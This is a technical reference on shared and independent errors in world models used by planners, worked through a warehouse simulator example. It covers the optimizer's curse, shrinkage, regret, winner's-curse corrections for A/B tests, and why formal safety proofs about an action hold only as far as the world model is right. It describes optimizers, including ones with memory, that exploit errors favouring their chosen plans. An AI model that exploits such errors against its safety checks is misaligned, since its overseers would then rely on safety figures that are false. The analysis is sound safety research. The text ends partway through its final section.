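# Shared and Independent Errors When One World Model Guides Many Decisions

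## What are shared and independent errors, and which of them affect a choice?

A world model predicts the outcomes of possible actions, and an AI system can use one to choose among those actions or to check that an action is safe. To choose an action, the system tries candidates inside the model, scores each predicted outcome, and carries out the candidate with the best score. Some world models are hand-written simulators, and others are neural networks trained on recordings. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) studies planners that use learned models. One network compresses a camera image into a list of numbers, another predicts how those numbers will change under a sequence of movements, and the planner executes the sequence whose predicted end is closest to an image of the goal.

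Most of what follows uses the example of a warehouse where a planning program runs the same simulator every morning. The program compares ten plans for the day, which differ in how they batch the orders, which aisles the robots use and how many packing stations open. The simulator predicts how many orders each plan will ship before the evening cutoff, and the program adopts the plan with the highest prediction. The model error of a plan is the predicted value minus the true expected value. If a plan that ships 900 orders on average ships only 870 on a day when a conveyor jams, the shortfall of 30 orders is bad luck, not model error.

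Some proposals for provably safe AI also use the world model to check actions. Before a system may act, a verifier has to produce a mathematical proof that the action keeps the risk of harm under a set limit. Theorems are about mathematical objects, so the proof has to be about a description of, say, a warehouse floor rather than the floor itself. The world model is that description. Such a proof is very useful because it covers every case the model contains, including cases no tester would have thought of. But it shows that the risk is below the limit only if the model is right. If the model puts the risk too low, the theorem is still true, but the real risk is higher than the proven figure by the amount of the error.

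### Four parts of one error

The error of plan *i* on day *t* can be split into four parts:

error = a + b(t) + c(kind of plan) + ε(t, i)

The first part, *a*, is the same for every plan on every day. For example, the simulator's builders may have forgotten the staff's two breaks, which makes every prediction 40 orders too high. The second part, *b*, is the same for all ten plans of one morning but changes from morning to morning. On Tuesday the forecast of incoming lorries was wrong, so the simulator overestimated every plan for that day by 25 orders. Both parts are common offsets, errors that raise or lower every option in a decision equally.

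The third part is a shared error, which affects plans of the same kind. In the simulator, robots can pass each other in the narrow aisles, but on the real floor they can't. The prediction is therefore too high for any plan that sends many robots through those aisles, and it will be too high for similar plans tomorrow and next month. The last part, *ε*, is independent error. The simulator runs through the day a limited number of times with random order arrivals and averages the results, so each plan's average is a little too high or too low by chance, and this chance error is drawn anew each day.

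In an invented example, the shared part of the error has a variance of 300 across kinds of plan (a standard deviation of about 17 orders), and the fresh noise has a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10). Together they give a variance of 400, or a standard deviation of 20 orders. The error correlation ρ is the share of this variance that recurs from one decision to another, with the common offsets left out, so here ρ = 300/400 = 0.75.

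Only errors that differ between plans can affect a choice. Subtracting the prediction for plan *j* from the prediction for plan *i* on the same morning cancels *a* and *b*, which are in both predictions. This leaves the true difference between the plans, plus the difference of their shared errors, plus the difference of their noise. The program acts only on such differences, so it would adopt the same plan whether the simulator's predictions were, on average, 40 orders too high, 400 too high or exactly right.

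Whether an error cancels depends on which options are being compared. If all ten plans use the narrow aisles to the same extent, the aisle error is also an offset that morning and doesn't affect the choice. An offset stops cancelling when the value of one option comes from a source other than the model. If the manager can also hire an outside firm that guarantees 880 orders, the 40 orders the model wrongly adds to each in-house plan favour those plans over the firm.

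Real offsets can be large. In the systems that Lu and colleagues tested, between 35 and 83 percent of the variance in the error of the planner's scores was a constant for the situation at hand. Every planner in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) was too optimistic by nearly the same amount. Lu and colleagues add that multiplying all predictions by the same positive number also preserves their order, so this error doesn't affect the choice either. But they note that the same mistake about every plan's outcome may not be the same mistake about its value. If the simulated robots are all 10 percent too fast, the model overestimates the number of orders by more for a plan with forty robots than for a plan with ten. In their planners, the score is the squared distance between the predicted outcome and the goal, so shifting all predicted outcomes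 identically has the same effect as moving the goal. That reorders the candidates only when the shift is about as large as their distance from the goal.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if two policies (rules for acting) have one order under the model and the opposite order in reality. A common offset doesn't change the order, so it never makes a model exploitable in this sense. The paper also proves that if policies may change their rule over time, any model whose ranking differs at all from the true one strictly reverses at least one pair, except for models that assign every policy the same value. The theorem doesn't establish how often a planner will encounter a reversed pair or how much it will lose as a result.

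A shared error that leaves the ranking of plans unchanged can still affect a check against a fixed threshold, because the check compares a prediction with a fixed number rather than with another prediction. Suppose that no plan may bring a robot within 1 metre of a person, and that simulated robots stop 0.3 metres shorter than real ones under every plan. The simulator still ranks the plans correctly by clearance. But a plan with a predicted clearance of 1.2 metres passes the check even though its real clearance is 0.9 metres, and the same error affects every plan with a predicted clearance between 1.0 and 1.3 metres. One could even formally prove that all of these plans satisfy the 1-metre rule in the simulator. A model that ranks every plan correctly can therefore still be unfit for verification, where all four parts of the error matter.

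### Why the winner tends to be overrated

The shared part and the noise still affect the choice, and choosing the highest estimate favors options whose errors make them look better than they are. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes this effect in planning with learned models. The optimizer keeps concentrating its evaluations on action sequences for which the model's error is favorable, so a good predicted score is not enough evidence that the plan will reach its goal. Decision analysts had encountered the effect long before, and Smith and Winkler (2006) named it in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased, that is, right on average.

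*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short general proof. The winner is the option with the highest estimate, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. The overestimate is the winner's estimate minus its true value. Replacing the winner's true value with the best option's can't increase this difference, because the best option is worth at least as much. Replacing the winner's estimate with the best option's can't increase it either, because the winner has the highest estimate. This leaves the best option's estimate minus its own true value. Which option is best doesn't depend on the errors, so this last quantity averages zero. The overestimate is never smaller than that quantity, so it averages zero or more. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed or independent.

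For the size of the effect one does need a distribution. Take *n* options with the same true value and give each an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The planner picks the option with the largest error, for there is nothing else to tell them apart. The expected overestimate is therefore

overestimate = σ × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. All *n* draws lie below a value z with probability Φ(z)ⁿ, with Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, nΦ(z)ⁿ⁻¹φ(z), with φ the normal density, and m(n) is the average of z under that density. It is 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. After that it creeps: about 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand. For large *n* it grows like √(2 log n), the form that Lu and colleagues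 use for near-tied candidates, though at ten options that expression gives 2.15 and is well off.

When the program chooses among ten equally good warehouse plans, each of a different kind, the expected overestimate is 1.54 × 20, or about 31 orders. On average, it predicts about 931 orders for a plan that will ship 900. Each part of the error contributes in proportion to its variance, so about 23 of the 31 orders come from shared error and 8 from noise.

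Overestimation is worst when the options are equal. When one option is clearly better, it is usually chosen because of its true value rather than its error, and its own estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler calculated the overestimate for three options with true values −Δ, 0 and +Δ and errors of standard deviation 1, but their simulation contained a mistake. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the figures. The corrected overestimate is larger and shrinks more slowly as the options move apart. At a separation of 1.0, it is 0.54 rather than 0.22. The old figures still appear in Ben-Haim's notes, among other places.

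| Separation Δ | Overestimate as printed in 2006 | Corrected overestimate (2007) | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

A common offset adds to the disappointment that selection causes. In *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) add a constant 0.5 to every estimate in the equal-values case. The ranking doesn't change, and the disappointment rises by 0.5 whatever the number of options. With four options it is 1.53, of which selection causes 1.03; with ten it is 2.04, of which selection causes three quarters. They also tried to separate the two effects in records of 5,610 transport infrastructure projects with a combined cost overrun of $2.77 billion, and attributed only about 24 percent of the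 overrun to systematic bias in the estimates. That figure depends on a statistical model, because nobody learns what a rejected project would have cost. Still, it suggests that selection can cause most of the disappointment in real decisions, and that training estimators to be less optimistic would leave most of the overrun in place.

### Correlation among the options of one decision

The derivation above assumed that the errors in the predictions for the ten plans are independent, but often they aren't, because the predictions have components in common. Ben-Haim reproduces an example from Smith and Winkler in which two options are equally good and each one's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the two errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, so the option with the higher estimate is overrated on average. If the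 errors are perfectly correlated, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so whichever option is chosen, its estimate is right on average.

In between, the effect follows from the cancelling of offsets. If the errors of any two options have correlation *r*, one can write each error as σ(√r·B + √(1−r)·Zᵢ), with the same B for all options and a separate Zᵢ for each. B is a common offset. It can't influence which option wins, and it averages zero. The planner selects on the Zᵢ alone, so the expected overestimate is

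σ × √(1−r) × m(n)

If the warehouse's daily offset *b* has a variance of 1,200, the errors in single predictions have a variance of 1,600, or a standard deviation of 40 orders. Then r is 1,200/1,600 = 0.75, the square root of 1 − r is 0.5, and the expected overestimate is 1.54 × 40 × 0.5, or 31 orders, as before. Somebody who audits only single predictions may leave out the factor of 0.5 and expect an overestimate of 62 orders.

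Correlation among the *true values* has the opposite effect. It raises the expected overestimate, because when the options' true values are similar, the planner selects mostly on the errors. A Chinese-language summary of Smith and Winkler's article, also titled *The Optimizer's Curse*, attributes both findings to them, and the one on true values is easy to derive. Let the true values have variance τ² and correlation *s*. The part of each option's estimate that is not shared with the others then has a true component with variance A = τ²(1−s) and an error component with variance E = σ²(1−r). The highest estimate is expected to exceed the average by √(A+E) × m(n), and a fraction E/(A+E) of this is error, so the expected overestimate is m(n) × E/√(A+E). A higher *s* lowers A and so raises the overestimate. With ten options, τ = σ = 1 and independent errors, the overestimate rises from 1.09 at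 s = 0 to 1.38 at s = 0.75, and to 1.54 when the true values are perfectly correlated.

The correlation *r* is between the errors of different plans on the same morning, and it makes those errors less likely to change which plan is chosen. It differs from the error correlation ρ, which is between the errors of the same kind of plan on different days, such as a narrow-aisle plan on Monday and another on Tuesday. ρ has no effect on a single morning with ten plans of ten kinds, so the expected overestimate is 31 orders whether the variance of 400 is all shared, all noise, or split 300 to 100. ρ starts to matter when the program uses the same simulator again the next day, which the rest of this reference covers.

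### Choosing from the top tenth

A planner could choose at random among the top 10 percent of predictions instead of taking the best one, which might reduce the error it picks up. Such a rule is called a quantilizer when the candidates come from a base distribution, a reference distribution over actions whose risk is considered acceptable, such as what people normally do. *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?* (2019) describes a closely related problem, in which companies must pick the M most promising of N proposals. Each estimate is a true value plus an error, and the selected group gets better as the errors get smaller.

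If the true values and errors in a large pool of options are independent and normal, each with standard deviation 1, the estimates have a standard deviation of √2. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimates for the top tenth of options average 1.755 × √2 = 2.48 above the mean. True value and error have equal variances, so each contributes half of this, or 1.24. Choosing at random from the top tenth therefore gives an average error of 1.24, slightly more than the 1.09 from taking the best of ten options drawn from the same pool. The average error is 0.56 for the top half of the pool and 1.88 for the top hundredth.

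Only the normal distribution keeps the mixture of truth and error the same however hard one selects. Suppose the warehouse simulator also has a bug that credits one plan in a thousand with 500 orders it will never ship. Nearly all such plans land in the top tenth, where they make up 1 percent of the candidates and add about 5 orders to the average error. They make up almost all of the top thousandth. With such errors, mild selection is worth far more than the normal calculation implies.

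### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is Bayesian. It treats each estimate as a noisy measurement and combines it with what one would have expected beforehand. If true values have mean M and variance τ², and errors have variance σ², the best guess at a plan's value is

M + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (prediction − M)

This pulls, or shrinks, every prediction toward the ordinary. Let plans in the warehouse average 900 orders with a standard deviation of 20, and let someone have removed the offsets already. With σ also 20 the factor is one half, and a prediction of 960 becomes 930. (An offset of 40 that nobody had removed would still leave 20 orders too many in every shrunken figure.)

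*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that this shrinkage removes the curse. Each plan's shrunken estimate is the average true value of such plans given all the predictions. The winning plan is chosen using those same predictions, so its true value on average equals its shrunken estimate. The choices are also at least as good on average as before, because the rule picks the plan with the highest average true value given the predictions.

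When all plans have the same expected value and the same error variance, shrinkage changes their predicted values but not their ranking. It can change the ranking when some predictions are less reliable than others. Suppose a novel plan has a prediction of 960 with an error standard deviation of 40, and a familiar plan has a prediction of 940 with an error standard deviation of 10. Both predictions shrink toward the expected value of 900, with factors of 0.2 for the novel plan and 0.8 for the familiar one. The novel plan's prediction falls to 912 and the familiar plan's to 932, so the familiar plan now ranks higher.

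All of this requires the right variances, and shared error makes them easy to get wrong. Rerunning a simulator with new random numbers is the natural way to measure its noise, but it misses the narrow-aisle error, which is identical in every run. The reruns show a variance of 100 instead of the true 400, so the factor comes out as 0.8 and the prediction of 960 shrinks only to 948, which is still 18 orders too high. The assumed spread of true values must also be right. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that the guarantee fails if the real values come from a different distribution than the assumed one, and that assuming a very wide spread amounts to taking the estimates at face value. Smith and Winkler address this with a hierarchical prior, which uses the estimates to help set the mean toward which they shrink, but it can't reveal an error shared by all runs.

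A second popular remedy has the same problem. It uses one set of estimates to choose an option and another, independent set to estimate that option's value. If the errors in the two sets are truly independent, the second estimate is unbiased. But if both sets come from the same simulator, only the noise differs, and the simulator's own errors appear in both. In the example with ten equal plans, the second run removes 8 of the 31 phantom orders and leaves the other 23.

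### Overestimation and regret

Overestimating the value of a choice is different from making a bad choice. Regret is the value of the best available option minus the value of the option chosen. When ten plans are equally good, the program overestimates its pick by 31 orders but has no regret, because no other plan would have shipped more. *The optimizer's curse*, a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, makes the same distinction for a decision tree in which chance determines the situation and the decision maker then picks whichever of two options looks better. Even if the decisions are the best possible given the available information, the estimated value of the whole tree will still be too high.

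Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, give an identity for regret: regret = (winner's estimate − winner's true value) − (winner's estimate − best option's true value). The identity may also explain the mistake in Smith and Winkler's table. They said only that the simulation was at fault, but the misprinted numbers fit the winner's estimate minus the value of the *best* option. If so, subtracting the old column from the corrected one gives the regret: 0 when the options are equal, 0.27 at a separation of 0.4, 0.32 at 1.0, 0.16 at 2.0 and 0.07 at 3.0. These figures agree with the probabilities of a correct choice in the last column. Regret is highest at middling separations, where mistakes are still common and the options differ enough for a wrong choice to lose value. Overestimation is highest when the options are equal and a wrong choice loses nothing.

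A correction that reduces the overestimate may therefore do nothing for the regret, and vice versa. In simulations by Berman and colleagues of experiments with several treatments, picking the treatment with the highest uncorrected average gave the lowest regret whenever the treatments differed. Methods that split the data were better for getting an unbiased estimate of the winner's value when the treatments were similar. In the warehouse, if the true values of the ten plans vary independently with a standard deviation of 20 orders, the best plan is on average 31 orders better than a typical one and the chosen plan is 22 better. The regret is therefore 9 orders, and the overestimate is 22. Correct shrinkage reduces the overestimate to zero, but the regret stays at 9 because the program still adopts the same plan.

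Regret can also be bounded without probabilities. Lu and colleagues prove such a bound for their planners, and the same idea applies here. D is the largest error left on any option after removing the offset and rescaling that leave the smallest remainder. The chosen plan can be overrated by at most D and the best plan underrated by at most D, so the loss is at most 2D. If D is 15 orders, the program never loses more than 30, and if the best plan leads the second-best by more than 30, the program is certain to find it.

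Shared error doesn't always add to regret. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö construct a case with twenty options of two types, all overrated, in which removing the systematic bias makes the selected options worse by about 0.4 on average. The bias happened to favour the type that was better to choose from, which can't be relied on in general. In the warehouse example, running the simulator enough times to eliminate the noise would lower the regret from 9 orders a day to about 7.5. Repairing the faults that recur with each kind of plan, without reducing the noise, would lower it to about 3.

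## Do independent errors average out over many decisions?

The warehouse program consults the same simulator every morning, so it adopts a hundred plans in a hundred working days. If it picks the best-looking plan each morning, independent errors add up just as fast as shared ones. Independent errors average out, and only shared ones add up, when no choice depends on the forecasts. The same is true when the program makes one choice for the whole season, with a qualification about how many plans it compares.

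### Forecasts that don't affect a choice

Suppose a manager has already fixed the plan for every day of the season and only wants to know how many orders it will ship. With the offsets removed, the simulator's errors average zero and have standard deviation σ, and the errors on any two days have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum over T days consists of T variances of σ² and T(T − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by T² gives the variance of the average error:

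σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/T]

A longer season shrinks only the term that contains T. In the warehouse, σ is 20 orders and ρ is 0.75, so after 100 days the average error still has a standard deviation of about 17 orders. If all of the error were independent noise, the standard deviation would be 2 orders.

The effective number of decisions expresses the same thing as a count. It is the number of independent errors whose average would vary this much, so one sets σ² divided by that number equal to the variance above and solves:

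effective number = T/(1 + (T − 1)ρ)

For 100 decisions and a correlation of 0.1, this is 100/10.9, or about 9.2. Even with this small correlation, errors over a hundred decisions average out only about as well as they would over nine independent ones. A thousand decisions give 9.9, and no number of decisions gives more than 1/ρ, which is 10. In the warehouse the limit is 1.33, so a long season does little to average out the simulator's errors.

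When errors are more strongly correlated between some pairs of days than others, ρ in these formulas is the average correlation over all pairs. Suppose the manager rotates through ten kinds of plan over the 100 days, with errors that are identical within a kind and unrelated between kinds. Each day then shares its error with 9 of the other 99 days, so the average correlation is about 0.09 and the effective number is exactly 10, the number of kinds.

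Work on robot planners also finds that averaging reduces independent errors but not shared ones. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider recorded demonstrations that scatter around a correct sequence of movements, all with the same offset. They prove that averaging K demonstrations divides the expected loss from the scatter by K but doesn't change the loss from the offset. In simulated robot-arm tasks where their world model predicted badly, executing the average of the 30 nearest demonstrations solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while using the model to choose among demonstrations solved at most 87. This is only indirect evidence about model error, because the scatter is in the movements and not in predicted values, but it shows how much performance can drop when a planner chooses among demonstrations instead of averaging them.

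### Choosing the best-looking plan every morning

The program now chooses among ten equally good plans on each of 100 mornings, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. In one version, every plan gets a new error every morning. In the other, the same ten kinds of plan come up every morning, and each kind keeps the same error all season.

On any single morning the expected overestimate is 1.54 in both versions. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, however strongly the terms depend on each other. This rule, called linearity of expectation, gives the expected cumulative exploitation, the sum of the overestimates of all the chosen plans:

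T × σ × m(n) = 100 × 1 × 1.54 = 154

The expected total overestimate is 154σ whether the errors are fresh, recurring, or correlated to any degree in between. The warehouse's σ is 20 orders, so the program's predictions for the season are too high by about 3,080 orders on average.

Averaging normally works because errors of opposite sign cancel, but the program almost never picks a plan with a negative error. It does so only when all ten errors are negative, which happens on one morning in 1,024. The law of large numbers still holds, but it applies to the error of the *chosen* plan, which has a mean of 1.54. A longer season therefore brings the average error closer to 1.54 and makes disappointment more certain.

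The correlation does change the spread of the total. The largest of ten standard normal draws has a standard deviation of 0.587. With fresh errors, the total over 100 mornings has a standard deviation of 10 × 0.587, or about 5.9. With recurring errors, the program picks the same kind of plan and repeats the same mistake every morning, so the standard deviation is 100 × 0.587, or about 59. At ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 12.

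With fresh errors, nearly every warehouse owner will see a total close to 154. With recurring errors, about 8 percent would see less than half of that and 10 percent would see more than one and a half times as much. In that case, 154 is an average over many possible simulators, but each warehouse has only one.

Regret follows the same rule. When the plans' true values differ, the program loses an average of 9 orders a day, or about 900 over 100 mornings, whether the errors are fresh or shared.

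Shrinking the predictions also works the same way in both versions, on average. If the shrinkage that Smith and Winkler propose uses the right variances, the expected overestimate is zero each morning and therefore zero for the season. The remaining errors are as likely to be negative as positive, so independent ones partly cancel over many mornings. If true values and errors both have standard deviation 1, the true value of the chosen plan differs from its shrunken estimate with a standard deviation of 0.71. Over 100 mornings, the total difference has a standard deviation of 7 if plans and errors are new every morning, and 71 if the same ones recur.

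All of this requires each decision, considered alone, to look the same in the two versions. An optimizer with memory can break this condition by finding the recurring error and returning to it. A choice that changes the next day's options, for instance by leaving orders unshipped, can also break it. A cap on each decision, such as a KL budget (a limit on how far the choice may depart from a base distribution), can reduce the daily overestimate, but by linearity the remaining overestimates still add up.

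### Choosing one plan for the whole season

Suppose instead that the program draws up ten plans, each specifying what to do on all 100 days of the season. It adds up the simulator's predictions for each plan and chooses once. With this method, called whole-plan selection, independent errors do average out.

The error in a plan's total has variance Tσ²[1 + (T − 1)ρ], which is T² times the variance of the average error. With T = 100, σ = 1 and independent errors, its standard deviation is 10, so the best-looking of ten such plans is overrated by 1.54 × 10, or about 15. At ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation is 33 and the overestimate is 51. With one fully shared error per plan, the standard deviation is 100 and the overestimate is 154.

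| Error correlation ρ | Effective number of decisions | Best of 10 options at each of 100 decisions: mean overestimate (standard deviation) | Best of 10 plans for all 100 decisions: mean overestimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 154 (5.9) | 15 (5.9) |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 154 (12) | 51 (19) |
| 1 | 1 | 154 (59) | 154 (59) |

The table assumes that all options have the same true value and that their errors are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. It also assumes that the list of options doesn't depend on the errors and that no decision affects a later one. Under these assumptions, the whole-plan overestimate is the step-by-step overestimate divided by the square root of the effective number of decisions.

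The difference comes from whether the program averages or chooses first. In whole-plan selection, the good and bad luck within each plan mostly cancels before the program compares the totals. In step-by-step selection, the program picks out the good luck first, so there is nothing left to cancel it. For the warehouse, where the correlation is 0.75, whole-plan selection helps very little, reducing the overestimate for the season from 3,080 orders to about 2,670.

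The overestimate also depends on how many plans the program compares and how it builds them. Ten options on each of 100 days can be combined into 10¹⁰⁰ season plans. If the program could compare them all, the winner would take the best-looking option every day, and its overestimate would again be 154. An ordinary search compares far fewer plans. With a million unrelated plans and independent errors, the overestimate is about 49, and reaching 154 that way would take roughly 10⁵³ plans. But a planner that scores each day separately and joins the winners reaches 154 with only 1,000 evaluations. A program described as choosing among whole plans may therefore be selecting step by step inside the model.

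Choosing among whole plans reduces the overestimate, but it also reduces the real value gained from using the simulator. The table doesn't show this because it makes all options equally good. Suppose instead that true values vary with a standard deviation of 1, like the errors, and that both are drawn afresh each day. Step-by-step selection then gains 109 units of real value over the season compared with random choice, and overestimates the total by 109. Choosing the best of ten season plans reduces both figures by nine tenths, to 11.

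The result changes if the true quality of each kind of plan persists from day to day while the errors are fresh. Step-by-step selection still gains 109 and overestimates by 109, because each morning's noise influences the choice. If the program instead adds up 100 days of predictions for each kind of plan and sticks with the kind that has the highest total, it gains 153 and overestimates by only 1.5. Whole-plan selection is therefore most useful when the real differences between options last longer than the errors. In the warehouse, most of the error lasts as long as the differences, so choosing one kind of plan for the season lowers the daily regret only from 9 orders to 7.5.

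Sometimes the program chooses a number rather than one of several separate plans. Suppose it decides how many robots to send through the narrow aisles, and the warehouse ships d²/2 fewer orders a day when this number differs from the best one by d. Suppose the simulator overestimates the benefit of each additional robot by g orders a day, where g can be negative, averages zero and has a standard deviation of 4. The program then maximizes gd − d²/2, so it chooses d = g. On average, it overestimates the result by g², or 16 orders a day, and actually loses 8. If it chooses a new number each day and the errors are independent, the overestimates add up to 1,600 orders in 100 days. If it chooses one number for the whole 100-day season, the variance of the average g is 100 times smaller, and the total overestimate is only 16 orders. With a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between the daily errors, that total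 would be 174 orders, and with ρ = 1 it would be 1,600.

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) studies problems of this second type, in which a decision rule has adjustable parameters and the data consist of n independent samples, which correspond to the days. The paper derives a formula to subtract a bias of order 1/n. Independence is essential because, if the samples share an error, collecting more of them from the same source won't reduce the bias below the level set by that error.

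### Adding up the effects of launched features

Technology companies face a version of the step-by-step problem when they use A/B tests. Before changing its website, a company shows the new version to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. It launches the changes that look good, and at the end of the year it adds up their measured effects to estimate how much a team has contributed. An A/B test measures a change's effect directly rather than through a world model, and much of its error comes from chance differences between the groups. These sums are therefore a good test of whether independent errors average out.

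Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, addressed the problem for features launched after online experiments. As *MUSE* (2025) summarizes it, adding up the effects of only the significant experiments overestimates the total, and Lee and Shen propose estimators that remove the bias.

To derive the size of the bias, let a feature have true effect a, let its measured effect have standard error s, and suppose the company launches it if the measured effect exceeds k. Let z = (k − a)/s. The company launches the feature with probability 1 − Φ(z), and when it does, the measured effect is too high by s × φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)) on average. Multiplying the two gives sφ(z), the amount the feature is expected to add to the total error before anyone knows whether it will launch. The expected error of the total is the sum of these amounts over all the features the company tests, including those it doesn't launch.

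If a company tests 100 features that each have a true effect of 1 and a standard error of 1, and launches those that measure above 1.96, it will launch about 17. Their true effects will add up to 17, but their measured effects will add up to 42. Running twice as many experiments would double both totals and leave the ratio of true to measured effects at 0.4. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) makes the same point about cumulative returns. This upward bias persists even with infinitely many experiments, as long as each has a finite sample, and it is worse when effects are small relative to the noise.

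Nobody knows the true effects, so a correction has to estimate them. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes Lee and Shen's method as plugging in estimates for the unknown quantities and getting confidence intervals from the bootstrap, which recomputes the result on many resampled versions of the data. The method corrects the total but not individual experiments. Plugging in noisy values introduces error. In the example above, using each measured effect in place of the true one in the formula would subtract about 22 on average, when the actual excess is 25.

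The clearest numbers come from Amazon's A/B tests from 2023. In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, Kessler follows Lee and Shen in proving that the sum is biased upward, then compares it with a sum of shrunken estimates for those tests. With the ordinary sum scaled to 1, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.970 to 1.030, and the corrected sum is 0.413. The interval is narrow because random scatter averages out over many tests, but the bias does not average out, so the whole interval lies far above the corrected sum.

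The bias also varied between teams. The correction reduced one product group's contribution from 0.030 to 0.006 and another's only from 0.073 to 0.042, so a company that divided its budget by the uncorrected totals would have misallocated it. Amazon has no record of the true total to check these figures against, and the correction assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution. In Kessler's simulations, it still beat the ordinary sum unless the company had understated the variance of the true effects by a factor of more than four. He also assumes that the tests are independent and that the effects of features add. The upward bias doesn't depend on independence, because expected values add even when tests are correlated, but the narrow confidence intervals do. For example, if many of the tests had the same flaw in how they counted clicks, both intervals would be too narrow.

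Some corrections designed for A/B tests could do harm if applied to a world model. Mudd and colleagues at Meta shrink moderate estimates a good deal and very large ones hardly at all, to preserve the strongest signals. When true effects and noise have equal variances, their formula subtracts 0.86 standard errors from a measured effect of 3 standard errors, but only 0.38 from an effect of 10. That makes sense if very large measured effects are usually real. In the warehouse, a simulator bug that credits a plan with 500 extra orders produces an error of 25 standard errors, and the formula would remove about 3 of the 500. Ordinary shrinkage with the same variances would remove 250.

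Mudd and colleagues also note that correct shrinkage accounts for selection when a company tests many different changes and launches some, but not when it tests *one* change many times and keeps only the tests that pass. The second case matters for recurring options, and there the analysis must also model the selection explicitly. A warehouse manager would overlook this selection by judging narrow-aisle plans from the simulator's predictions on only those mornings when the program chose one. Noise made the plans look better on those mornings, so collecting more such mornings would not help.

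### Accidents

Lost orders add up, so their average total reasonably summarizes how many the warehouse loses, but an average can be badly misleading for accidents.

Suppose that every morning the program can choose to run the robots at full speed past the packing stations, and that doing so causes one accident that day. The simulator usually predicts the danger, but with probability 0.1 it overrates this option so much that the program chooses it. By linearity of expectation, the expected number of accidents over 100 days is 10, whether the simulator's error is drawn independently each morning or once for all 100 days.

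With independent errors, the number of accidents is binomial, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The chance of a season without accidents is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. With a shared error, there is a 90 percent chance of no accidents and a 10 percent chance of 100, an outcome that is almost impossible with independent errors.

Which is worse depends on how many accidents the warehouse can survive. The table gives the chance of reaching a given number.

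| Accidents needed to ruin the warehouse | Chance of ruin with fresh errors | Chance of ruin with a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.997% | 10% |
| 5 | 97.6% | 10% |
| 10 | 54.9% | 10% |
| 14 | 12.4% | 10% |
| 15 | 7.3% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 10% |

If a single accident is fatal, a shared error is far better than independent errors because it makes at least one accident less likely. This is also true when accidents are rare. If the simulator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of overrating the dangerous option, 100 decisions with independent errors carry a 1 percent risk of disaster, while 100 decisions with a shared error carry the same 0.01 percent risk as a single decision. If the warehouse can repair the damage from each accident and fails only when the repairs exceed its reserves, independent errors are safer once the reserves cover at least 14 accidents. Similarly, an insurer can plan for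 roughly 10 claims a season but may not survive 100 at once.

When failures are partly correlated, the outcome falls between the fully independent and fully shared cases. A correlation of 0.1 between failures on different days raises the standard deviation of the number of accidents from 3 to 9.9. The chance of a season without accidents depends on the exact distribution. It is about 10 percent if the underlying accident rate varies from simulator to simulator according to a beta distribution, a standard choice for uncertain probabilities.

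When one accident is fatal, a shared error has an advantage over independent errors, but the advantage shrinks as the program considers more options. Suppose there are ten dangerous options, each with its own recurring error and its own 10 percent chance of looking like the best choice. The chance that at least one looks best is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, in which case the program takes a dangerous option every morning. A world model that covers thousands of kinds of action is likely to overrate at least one dangerous kind, and a thorough search is likely to find it.

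The number of accidents also depends on whether people can react in time. A shared error causes an accident on the first morning, so a manager who then halts the robots and repairs the simulator has at most one accident, and 0.1 on average. With fresh errors, stopping to look for the fault doesn't help much, because the error that caused Monday's accident is gone by Tuesday. But if a hundred warehouses start using the same simulator on the same morning, or if the harm takes months to become visible, a shared error may cause all 100 failures before anyone has a reason to stop.

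## What changes when the optimizer can learn where the error lies?

The expected overestimate over 100 mornings is 154σ for both fresh and recurring errors only if the program starts its search from scratch each day. Suppose instead that it keeps a record. Every morning it draws up ten new plans, all equally good, and the simulator makes the same error each time it evaluates a given plan. The program can adopt the new plan that looks best or return to the best-looking plan it has found so far.

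After t mornings the record holds 10t plans, so the simulator overrates the best-looking one by σ × m(10t) on average. That is 1.54σ on the first morning, 2.51σ on the tenth and 3.24σ on the hundredth. If σ is 20 orders, the daily overestimate rises from 31 orders to 65. Over the season, the daily overestimates add up to about 290σ, nearly twice the total without a record.

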